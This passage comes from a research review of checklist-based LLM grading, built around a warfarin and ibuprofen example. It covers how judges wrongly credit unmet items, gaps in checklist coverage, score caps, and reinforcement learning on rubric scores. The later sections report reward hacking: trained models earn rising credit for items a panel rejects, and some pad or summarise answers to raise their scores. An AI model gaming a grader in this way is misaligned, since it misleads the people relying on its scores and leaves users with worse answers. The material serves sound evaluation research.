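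Two other audits used human verdicts from the start. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 items. This is close to the 90–91% agreement that Mahmoud and colleagues found between the same model and the panel. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as graders of long research reports and found macro-F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.76 against human verdicts.

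### Three ways to credit a missing warning

Mahmoud and colleagues also studied why judges credit unmet items. They collected 53,447 cases from four training runs in which the training judge, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, had newly credited an item that all three panel members rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the item and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence about what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences by type of error. The table gives the share of each type and uses an invented item to show how that error could lead a judge to credit the warfarin answer.

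| Type of failure | Share | Example item | Why a judge might credit the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound item met | 36.0% | Recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen | It recommends paracetamol |
| Unstated content read in | 34.6% | Warns against ibuprofen | Suggesting paracetamol seems to imply avoiding ibuprofen |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | States which painkillers are unsafe with warfarin | It discusses painkillers |

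Any of these mistakes could hide the omission completely. In the weighted rubric given earlier, wrongly crediting the warning would raise the answer's score from 0.55 to 1.00.

Some cases are less serious than a missing warning. In nearly half of the second type, the answer makes the main claim but leaves out a required reason or qualification. For example, the woman would still be safe if an answer told her to avoid ibuprofen without mentioning bleeding.

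Better instructions may not help much with compound items. The grading prompt already included instructions to consider every part of an item, reject the item if any part was unmet, and explain each verdict. Yet in 32.9% of the cases, the judge accepted one required element and overlooked another.

These percentages don't show which items are riskiest, because that also depends on how many items of each kind the rubrics contain. If half of all items were compound, a 36% share of the errors would make them safer than average. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to give a structural reason and not to say what content was missing, which would favour categories like these. However, the mix of categories was much the same for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The mix also stayed stable during training, even though GPT-4o-mini's errors became more frequent.

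### Research reports and coding sessions

An item is harder to verify when the evidence could be anywhere in a long text. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern records of coding agents at work, which include messages and tool calls and average about 49,400 tokens.

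To produce the reference verdicts, a hired team and an internal group each labelled every item without seeing the other's labels or any model's verdicts. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers rechecked the evidence for the rest. The annotation took about 500 hours.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which gives met and unmet items equal importance:

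balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met items accepted + share of unmet items rejected)

Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy for each of four categories of item and average the results. Plain accuracy would be misleading for the coding records, where 698 of the 843 items were met. A judge that marked every item as met would be right 83% of the time without catching any omissions, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

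Of the 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding records (89.4%). The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, although their labels had helped set the reference. The best models of spring 2026 were about as accurate as careful people. Cheaper judges did worse, especially on coding records, where GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.3%.

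Peng and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two kinds of error. A score of 89.4% means the two rates average 10.6%, so GPT-5.4 could have credited anywhere from almost none to about a fifth of the unmet coding items.

The researchers read through the mistakes of frontier judges and found two main patterns. One is accepting partial evidence as if it fully satisfied an item. For example, an item about a table in a report required the row for one study to include its title, an F-test and industry diversification. The row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion but lacked the required details. It looked complete, as the warfarin answer does, and Qwen3.5-27B credited it.

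Rubrics in everyday use are probably harder to apply than these, because Peng and colleagues removed items that were subjective, relied on missing information or combined several independent conditions.

### Whether a second opinion helps

A second judge could catch what the first missed if the two made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. But judges this accurate would rarely make the same mistake by chance. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors made by either judge, independent mistakes would produce an overlap of about 4% on reports, well below the 16.1% found.

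*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found much stronger evidence of shared mistakes. It compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. When the decision models were confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answers 96.0% and 86.5% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Confident errors are an extreme case, and some may reflect questionable human labels. Still, a second judge will probably catch fewer omissions than its accuracy suggests.

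Asking the same judge several times has a similar limit. If it has probability *p* of judging an item correctly, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each verdict on an item is independently correct with probability *p*, the majority of three verdicts is correct with probability of about 0.90 when *p* = 0.8, but only 0.35 when *p* = 0.4. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but reinforces consistent ones. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding items that Peng and colleagues used to test voting. Its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

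Judges may disagree most about the most important items in strong answers. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges on the output of three research systems. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.654 on the weakest system and 0.398 on the strongest, where it fell to 0.314 for the most heavily weighted items. Part of this difference may arise because kappa tends to be lower when most items have the same verdict. Still, the result is a reason for caution with nearly complete answers, in which one important omission is easy to miss.

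### When a judge asks for too much

Peng and colleagues also found the opposite error, where a judge adds requirements that the item doesn't contain. One answer described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the item as unmet because the answer did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure. Similarly, a judge might reject "Don't take ibuprofen with your blood thinner" because the item says "warfarin". It would then report the warning as missing even though the answer gave the woman the warning she needs.

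This error can be common even when false negatives look rare. If 29% of the medical items were met, as assumed earlier, GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 10% of the met items in Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, and GPT-4o-mini about 23%. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each met item, a complete answer to a ten-item checklist has a 65% chance of failing at least one. A rule that flags any unmet item would then flag most complete answers. The pipeline for clinical notes limited this problem by flagging only critical facts.

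The problem is hard to avoid by picking a lenient judge, because leniency varied with the material. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records and more permissive with reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the opposite.

Changing the judge's instructions gave mixed results. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt, which told the judge to accept an item only if the text met it explicitly and completely, and a flexible one, which allowed equivalent wording. On reports, the strict prompt lowered the scores of four of the six judges tested. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible prompt raised the scores of two judges on reports and one on coding records. These tests used a fifth of the benchmark, probably with only about 30 unmet coding items, so a few verdicts could change a score substantially.

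### Writing items that are harder to misjudge

If judges often pass a compound item when the answer meets only half of it, the obvious remedy is to put one element in each item. "Warns against ibuprofen" would then be a separate item, and an answer could not earn credit for it by recommending paracetamol. This remedy follows from the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, but they did not compare split items with compound ones. Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. An answer could pass both "Warns against ibuprofen" and "Mentions bleeding" without saying that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so the second item should read "Says that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding".

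Graders can also give partial credit for a half-met item, but this seems to make the verdicts less reliable. In *ResearchRubrics*, allowing a middle grade lowered agreement between judges and people by about 20 points, though some decline is to be expected with three options instead of two.

An item should also state the exact claim. "Tells the user not to take ibuprofen while on warfarin" leaves less room for a loose match than "Addresses painkiller safety". Most judges in *RubricEval* (2026) did poorly on items about topic scope and general quality, which lack clear criteria. This offers some indirect support for exact wording, but the judges also did poorly on format requirements, so vagueness isn't the only difficulty. The paper compares different items, so it doesn't show that rewriting a vague item would improve the verdict.

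A small phrase can make an item less precise. Under the grading prompt in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, an answer doesn't need to include every example that an item lists after "such as". An answer that named only naproxen could therefore pass the item "Warns against anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen". If ibuprofen is essential, the item should require it by name.

Asking the judge to quote the passage that meets the item should make the judge less likely to credit content that the answer doesn't state. The warfarin answer has no sentence about ibuprofen to quote, and a program could check that the judge hadn't invented one. Quoting protects less well against loose matches, because the judge could still quote the sentence about paracetamol and accept it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this idea either.

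The nearest test of asking for a quotation before the verdict used explanations instead. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two small judges explained their verdicts beforehand, afterwards or not at all. Compared with explaining afterwards, explaining first made the judges better at rejecting unmet items but worse at accepting met ones. Explaining afterwards gave the highest overall accuracy in five of eight settings. For catching omissions, it may still be worth asking for the quotation first and accepting more false alarms.

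### Grading items together or one at a time

A judge can grade the whole checklist in one call or each item in a separate call, and Zhou and Tan's library supports both. Joint grading needs fewer calls, but the verdict on one item may influence the others. Psychologists call a similar problem in human ratings the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for individual qualities.

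Zhang and colleagues found that joint grading reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accept more of both the met and the unmet items throughout the list, especially in the early and middle parts. An essential item such as the ibuprofen warning might therefore be safer near the end, although the researchers did not test moving items. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with human verdicts.

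Stronger judges seem to handle joint grading well when the text is fairly short. Mahmoud and colleagues normally graded all the items together, and when they graded the medical items one at a time, agreement with the human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three newer judges both ways on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. They reached the same conclusions about how these judges compare with decision models in both modes, which is indirect evidence that the choice made little difference. They also note that separate grading raises the cost much less than it raises the number of calls.

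Peng and colleagues found that grading several items in one call had small and mixed effects on research reports, but on long coding records, every judge they tested lost accuracy with four or five items per call. GLM-5.1 fell by 35.4 points with five items. If it started near its full-benchmark score of 80.8%, that would put it below chance, which is hard to explain by divided attention alone. The small number of unmet items may have exaggerated the drop, and badly formatted output could have contributed, because the researchers assigned random verdicts when they couldn't read a judge's response. The warfarin answer is much closer in length to the medical answers than to a coding record, so a strong judge could probably grade its whole checklist in one call with little loss of accuracy.

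## What checklist authors fail to list

A judge can grade every item correctly and still miss an omission, because the score depends only on the listed items. This is why the warfarin answer scored 1.00 on the rubric whose author had forgotten the ibuprofen warning. Such a score is misleading because it looks like evidence that someone checked the answer for gaps and found none.

The risk depends on list coverage, the share of important elements that the checklist includes. Suppose ten elements matter and an answer has an independent 10% chance of omitting each one. If the checklist includes eight, an answer with a perfect score still has a 19% chance of lacking at least one of the other two (1 − 0.9²). If it includes only five, the chance is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). These figures are invented, and the real risk may well be higher, because answers probably tend to omit the same elements that the checklist's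 author overlooked.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires its expert rubric writers to ensure that any answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one is high-quality. This is the right goal, but a writer can't confirm it's been met by rereading the rubric, which doesn't show what's missing. The judge can't supply missing criteria either, because the same guidance restricts it to the rubric text and the answer.

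### Blind spots in each source of items

A user may leave a requirement out of a request because she doesn't know about it or because it seems too obvious to mention. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) calls these requirements implicit criteria. Someone who asks for a draft of an academic talk, for example, will expect clear research questions and a takeaway without asking for either. The researchers had a model break writing requests into checklist items, then compared the checklists with criteria that people had written or verified. The checklists averaged seven items and recovered only 28% of those criteria.

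Experts know more about what an answer needs, but they can forget things, and the doctors who write OSCE checklists often disagree about what to include. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared expert lists with model-written ones for 1,500 cases from HealthBench and RubricBench, and found signs of gaps in the expert lists. The paper's novelty score, which reflects valid items that the expert lists lack, ranged from 9% to 27%. The score depended heavily on which model judged the items, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

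A second expert may catch what the first forgot. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), a clinician wrote an ideal answer for each of five difficult clinical scenarios as the basis for a rubric, and another clinician reviewed the rubric for missing criteria. The paper doesn't report how often this review led to an addition.

The second review matters because a checklist drawn from a reference answer omits whatever that answer omits. In DeLucia and colleagues' test, most of HealthBench's "ideal" answers fell short of the doctors' own completeness criteria. A checklist based only on those answers would have lacked many things the doctors considered worth listing.

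Comparing candidate answers can't reveal what all of them omit. Ismail and colleagues tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 184 criteria, 108 of which clinicians had rated as critical. All three models failed the same 55 critical criteria (51%), so a list writer comparing their answers would have seen no difference on any of them. One scenario, about pre-eclampsia in a woman with asthma who was expecting twins, accounts for 33 of the 55. In the other four scenarios, all three models failed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria (31%).

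### Measuring list coverage

Researchers can't measure list coverage directly, because nobody has a complete list of what matters. They use an expert's list as a stand-in and count how much of it a generated list recovers:

measured coverage = expert items matched by at least one generated item / all expert items

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) applied this measure to due diligence, the vetting of a company or supplier before a deal. For each of four test tasks, a model read 5 to 17 documents and wrote a rubric without seeing the 58 to 73 items that senior practitioners had written. The table compares the paper's results, averaged over the four tasks, with those of the other two studies.

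| Study | Source of the generated list | Number of items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues, writing tasks | One prompt to a model | 15 | 39% |
| | Longer model-written list | 60 | 69% |
| | Web guidance only | 25 | 50% |
| | Model and web guidance | 55 | 74% |
| Qian and colleagues, health and general questions | Flat list | Not stated | 42–52% |
| | Tree of topics and subtopics | Not stated | 44–57% |
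| Karkehabadi and colleagues, due diligence | One prompt to a model | Not stated | 80% |
| | Five kinds of search, pooled | 336–478 | 88% |

The studies aren't directly comparable. In both due diligence and the clinical note experiments, the source contains most of the facts that the list should mention. But on one development task that the due diligence team examined closely, about 20% of the expert details the model missed required outside knowledge.

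Measured coverage also depends heavily on what counts as a match. Qian and colleagues scored the same flat lists with two judge models and got coverage of 52% and 42%. That 10-point gap is larger than the gain from using a tree instead of a flat list, which was 5 points with one judge and 2 with the other. Karkehabadi and colleagues used the same model to write the items and to decide which ones matched, with no human check.

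It is also unclear how to count a generated item that matches nothing on the expert list. *RubricRAG* counts such items as hallucinations in one measure, whereas Qian and colleagues credit them as novel if they are valid. If an expert omitted the ibuprofen warning and a model included it, the warning would count as an error under the first measure and a discovery under the second. If both the expert and the model omitted it, measured coverage could still be 100%.

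A checklist with high coverage can still lack the most important items. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research, counts every expert item equally when it calculates coverage, so a list could include nine of ten expert items and miss the only one that protects the user from harm.

### Attempts to widen the list

EvalAgent, the system that Wadhwa and colleagues built, looks for implicit criteria in advice people have published online. It turns the request into search queries, such as "what are the key components of an academic talk". A model rates the search results for expertise and relevance, keeps the best five pages for each query, and extracts their advice. EvalAgent then merges the advice into one list, rewrites it to fit the request, and ranks the items by relevance. The full version also includes items a model wrote without searching.

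The full version of EvalAgent recovered 74% of the human criteria, compared with 68% or 69% for model-written lists of 60 items. The gain was modest and varied between datasets. For short fiction, where experts had written the criteria, coverage rose from 54% to 62%, but EvalAgent's lists were also longer there, with 69 items. For another dataset, coverage rose from 82% to 86%. The model-written lists may have done so well on that dataset because a model had drafted the reference criteria and people had only verified them.

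First drafts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet met only 51% of the web items, compared with 77% of the items taken from the instruction and 73% of the human items. Human raters found the web items less obvious than model-written ones, but slightly less useful (2.46 against 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 3). The unmet web items are therefore probably a mix of real omissions and advice that a good answer can ignore.

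EvalAgent's tests covered only writing and planning tasks. For the warfarin question, its success would depend on what it searched for. A query about sprained ankles could easily return pages that recommend ibuprofen, so the system would also have to search for what people on warfarin should avoid.

Searching in different ways seems to help more than asking for more items. Karkehabadi and colleagues had the model go through the documents by contract provision, then by the people and companies named in several documents, and then by stated fact. Each new kind of search added 6 to 10 points of coverage, while generating more items with the existing searches added at most 1.5. Qian and colleagues make a similar claim after comparing their trees with repeated flat runs. However, they averaged the coverage of the flat runs instead of merging the lists, so the comparison doesn't show how much the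 flat runs covered together.

Another approach draws checklist items from comparisons between answers, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025). Yang, Zhang and colleagues object in *Rubric Armor* (2026) that such methods depend on whatever answers are available. A small test by Zhou and Tan also gives no sign that comparisons produce better checklists. On 100 pairs of answers, a checklist written from the instruction alone scored the preferred answer higher in 75 cases, and one based on comparing candidate answers did so in 70, a difference that could be due to chance.

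Yang and colleagues propose RubricArmor, a method that creates the revealing answer on purpose. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every item on the current rubric but has a serious defect. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the new items. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

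Against the rubric that omits the warning, the original warfarin answer would be a successful attack, because it gets full marks even though the woman could still take ibuprofen after reading it. But the attacker has to identify this danger and the quality judge has to recognise it. Otherwise, the process stops with the gap still there.

The researchers measured how often the rubrics gave the better answer a higher score on nine sets of paired answers, counting ties as half. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. Longer lists don't explain the improvement, since the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs. The gain on that benchmark varied from 0.9 to 11.5 points, depending on which of five models wrote the rubrics.

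These results are only indirect evidence about omissions, because a better answer may win for being more accurate instead of more complete. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric lacked an item, but the fault in the answer was a false statement, not an omission. *Rubricon* uses a similar method that includes a step for completeness, in which a model writes answers meant to satisfy the rubric and the pipeline turns any omissions it finds in them into new items.

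### The cost of a longer list

Adding everything that might matter improves coverage but makes the list harder to use. The 88% coverage in the due diligence study came from pools of several hundred items. When Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked these automatically and kept the top 60, coverage fell to 35%. A ranking that used the expert list kept the full 88%, so the right 60 items would have been enough.

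The automatic ranking was probably a poor choice because it favoured items that resembled others in the pool, which tends to fill a short list with near-duplicates and drop unusual requirements. The paper doesn't report how well a random selection would have done. A single prompt to the same model had covered 80%, so the simpler method did much better at a practical length, unless that list was also very long.

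Trivial items also dilute the important ones. *Autorubric* describes the rubrics of ResearcherBench, a benchmark of research questions, which contain 931 items. Nice-to-have details make up 35% of the items and are worth 1 point each, supporting points make up 51% and are worth 2, and core findings make up 14% and are worth 3. Core findings therefore account for just under a quarter of the points, so on a question with the average mix, an answer could omit all of them and still score about 77%.

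A stricter rule that flags an answer for any unmet item avoids the dilution but penalises nearly every answer, as the 62-fact method did when it flagged almost all the complete notes. It also penalises answers that are rightly brief. Someone who asks only whether she can take paracetamol with warfarin doesn't need advice about ice and bandages, and adding it to satisfy a long list may make the part she needs harder to find.

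The right answer is sometimes very brief, and a refusal is the extreme case. In tests of paired answers, *RubricBench* found that judges using rubrics they had written themselves were right in only about 25–30% of the safety cases, where random guessing should be right about half the time. With human rubrics, which spelled out when to refuse, accuracy rose above 90%. The self-written rubrics may have favoured the wrong answer, perhaps because they rewarded helpful content, which a refusal doesn't have.

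Ismail and colleagues raise a related concern about treatment that a doctor should withhold. In their scenario, a patient had a ruptured aorta at a hospital without a vascular surgeon, and the correct plan was not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped during transfer. They argue that grading that rewards completeness doesn't naturally capture a decision to withhold treatment. Their rubric included such an item, but a rubric author who mainly asks what else the answer could recommend may not think of it.

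### Should a critical omission cap the score?

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that completeness cannot be a simple share of items met. They propose that omitting a safety-critical item should cap the score, however good the rest of the answer is:

final score = min(score, cap) if any critical item is unmet

Capping the score at 0.50 when the warning is missing would fail the warfarin answer even if all items counted equally. A similar cap in the ResearcherBench example would prevent any number of minor details from making up for a missing core finding.

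This is a narrative review. One person screened its sources, and it describes the proposal as unvalidated. Its main evidence that flat checklists hide critical omissions is the study by Ismail and colleagues, which reports an "inversion of clinical priority". The table shows the share of items each model met, grouped by the weight the clinicians had assigned.

| Weight | Number of items | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
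|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The models did clearly better on the trivial items, but there were only ten of these. They did about as badly on items of weight 3 and 4 as on the critical ones, so performance didn't steadily worsen as importance rose. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%. Some failures weren't plain omissions. In the pre-eclampsia case, the models simply called the drug labetalol contraindicated, but the rubric required them to weigh its benefits against the risk from the woman's asthma.

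The data also don't show that a flat checklist would have hidden the problem. Across the five scenarios combined, the three models met 33%, 36% and 45% of the items, and earned 31%, 34% and 43% of the points when the items were weighted. Both sets of scores are low, and each model's two scores differ by only about two points. The study didn't test a holistic judge, so its claim that such a judge would have missed the inversion is untested.

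The experiments with clinical notes provide better support. In them, a rule that flagged any missing critical fact caught far more omissions than averaging the same verdicts did. This rule resembles a cap, because other facts in the note can't compensate for the missing one.

A cap works only if the list of critical items is short. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, 59% of the items were critical, and every scenario had at least two critical items that all three models failed. A cap would therefore have applied to all 15 answers and could have given them the same score. A longer list also gives the judge more chances to trigger the cap by wrongly marking a met item as failed, and even the scenario with the fewest critical items had 12.

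A separate warning flag avoids some of this loss of information. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) mostly uses a flag, though it caps one sub-score when an answer fails to ask for essential information. Case authors define the critical errors before they see any answers, and a high total can't cancel the flag. Graders still report the other scores, so they can distinguish a good answer with one dangerous omission from a poor answer with several. Nobody has tested how reliably people or models apply this rubric.

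Neither a cap nor a flag helps with an omission that nobody listed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an unflagged answer is free only of the critical errors specified in advance, and isn't necessarily safe.

### Catch-all items

An author who suspects that the checklist has gaps might add an item such as "Nothing important is missing". The judge then has to work out what a complete answer would include, which the checklist was supposed to specify. A judge that doesn't notice what is missing will probably mark the item as met and give an incomplete answer points for completeness.

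An experiment by Qian and colleagues shows how a broad question can miss specific failures. They edited correct answers so that each violated known rubric items, and judges had to identify exactly which ones. In one version, the judge first decided which broad areas of the rubric might contain a violation, then checked only the items in those areas. When the violations were spread over several areas, this two-step method lowered accuracy from 24% to 16% for one judge and from 41% to 38% for the other. If the judge wrongly cleared an area at the first step, it never checked the items that would have revealed the problem.

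Showing the judge each item's broad area as a heading, without asking about it, raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. "Drug safety" may therefore be useful as a heading above the item "Warns against ibuprofen", though "Is the answer complete on drug safety?" would be a poor substitute for that item.

The open question can still be useful outside the score. A judge could name anything it thinks is missing, and the rubric's author could decide whether to add it as an item for later answers. Yang and colleagues tested a similar idea in a version of RubricArmor where the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them. Average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 77.1% for the full method. On one of the nine sets, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. The researchers suggest this happened because unverified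 complaints led to items that penalised valid answers.

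## Experiments that train models on checklist scores

A checklist can also help train the model that writes the answers. If the list includes a warning about ibuprofen, the model should learn to give it. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes or add material that raises the score without helping the user.

### From item verdicts to a reward

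In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from a checklist, a training judge marks every item on every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of wanted items met + weight of unwanted items avoided) / total weight

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reward *R*ᵢ with the others for the same prompt:

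advantage of answer *i* = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the mean of the group's rewards and *σ* is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers the warfarin question four times. One answer meets every item on the weighted rubric and scores 1.00, and the other three omit the warning and score 0.55. The complete answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to include the warning. If all four omit it, or the training judge mistakenly credits all four with it, their rewards don't differ on that item and the model learns nothing from it. A warning that isn't on the list never affects the reward.

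### Favourable results in 2025

Two papers from July 2025 argued for this kind of training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with checklists for 130,000 user instructions. A larger model wrote each checklist by reading several answers of varying quality and listing the ways an answer could fail. It then scored pairs of new answers on each item, and a program helped score items it could check exactly, such as required keywords. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained Qwen to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average score, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers instead of groups.

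The table compares this with other ways of training the same model. The scores are from InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets. The reward models are separate networks that output a quality score without a checklist.

| Training signal | InFoBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 |
| Imitating a larger model's answers | 73.5 |
| Holistic judge | 76.1 |
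| Judge of four general qualities | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 |
| Checklist | 84.1 |

The comparison with the holistic judge is the most informative, because both methods used the same judge model, a nearly identical prompt and the same number of repeated scores. The model gained 6 points when trained with the checklist but became slightly worse when trained without it. Checklist training beat the better reward model by only 0.6 points. It was the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks, although Skywork did much better on one test of general helpfulness.

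In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every checklist item. The researchers then added an item to every list, at the maximum weight, that requires a direct response without excessive or off-topic information. This is largely an avoidance item, since it gives credit for leaving out unwanted content.

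Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training. The best version's scores were up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than those of a model trained on a holistic judge's ratings. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so the gains were not limited to answers graded by rubric.

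A smaller experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Holistic ratings | 23.9% |
| Holistic ratings, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

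Showing the holistic judge a reference answer, without any rubric, produced about two thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubrics significantly beat this method, but the difference was 0.3 points. Those rubrics were at a disadvantage because they did not use the reference answer.

The best version in the main experiments gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights. When Fox and colleagues studied clinical notes, however, separate verdicts caught far more omissions than one score based on a list. The best scoring method for detecting omissions is apparently not always the best one for training.

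### Credit for items the answer doesn't meet

A May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, is much less favourable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but the researchers did not use its grades for training.

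Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had credited for the first time since the previous check. They then calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited items

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
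| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was for items that the panel considered unmet. Larger models had the same problem. For the models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

These rates, including the 65%, apply only to new credit, not to the model's total score. Once real improvements become rare, random changes in the judge's verdicts make up a larger share of apparent new credit. Part of the rise may therefore have occurred because the model had stopped improving, rather than because it was getting better at fooling the judge.

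The panel's scores are consistent with that reading. With the weak judge, the medical reward as scored by the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, the same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training with the weak judge still improved the model overall on these measures, but most of the later training didn't help or made it worse.

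The researchers also found a way to estimate when to stop training without using the panel's scores. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

In the same test, letting the untrained model read the medical rubric raised the panel's score for its answers from 0.25 to 0.75, about twice what training with the weak judge achieved. The model may have copied some of the added content from the rubric items, but it clearly supplied missing elements much more easily when the rubric named them.

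### Higher scores for worse answers

A strong training judge gives less false credit, but the answers may still get worse in ways that the rubric doesn't measure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model on 500 prompts. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. Neither method produced a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the rubric judges chose the trained model while the judges without the rubric chose the original.

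The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the ratings changed with training, both on prompts from the same source as the training data and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Prompts like the training data | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
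| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of items is the cause. In a sample of 12,956 items from their medical rubrics, presence items, which give credit for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight, and avoidance items only 8.6%. HealthBench is less one-sided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. An author can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might become wrong, bloated or irrelevant. Adding content therefore raises the reward, with little penalty for the problems it can introduce.

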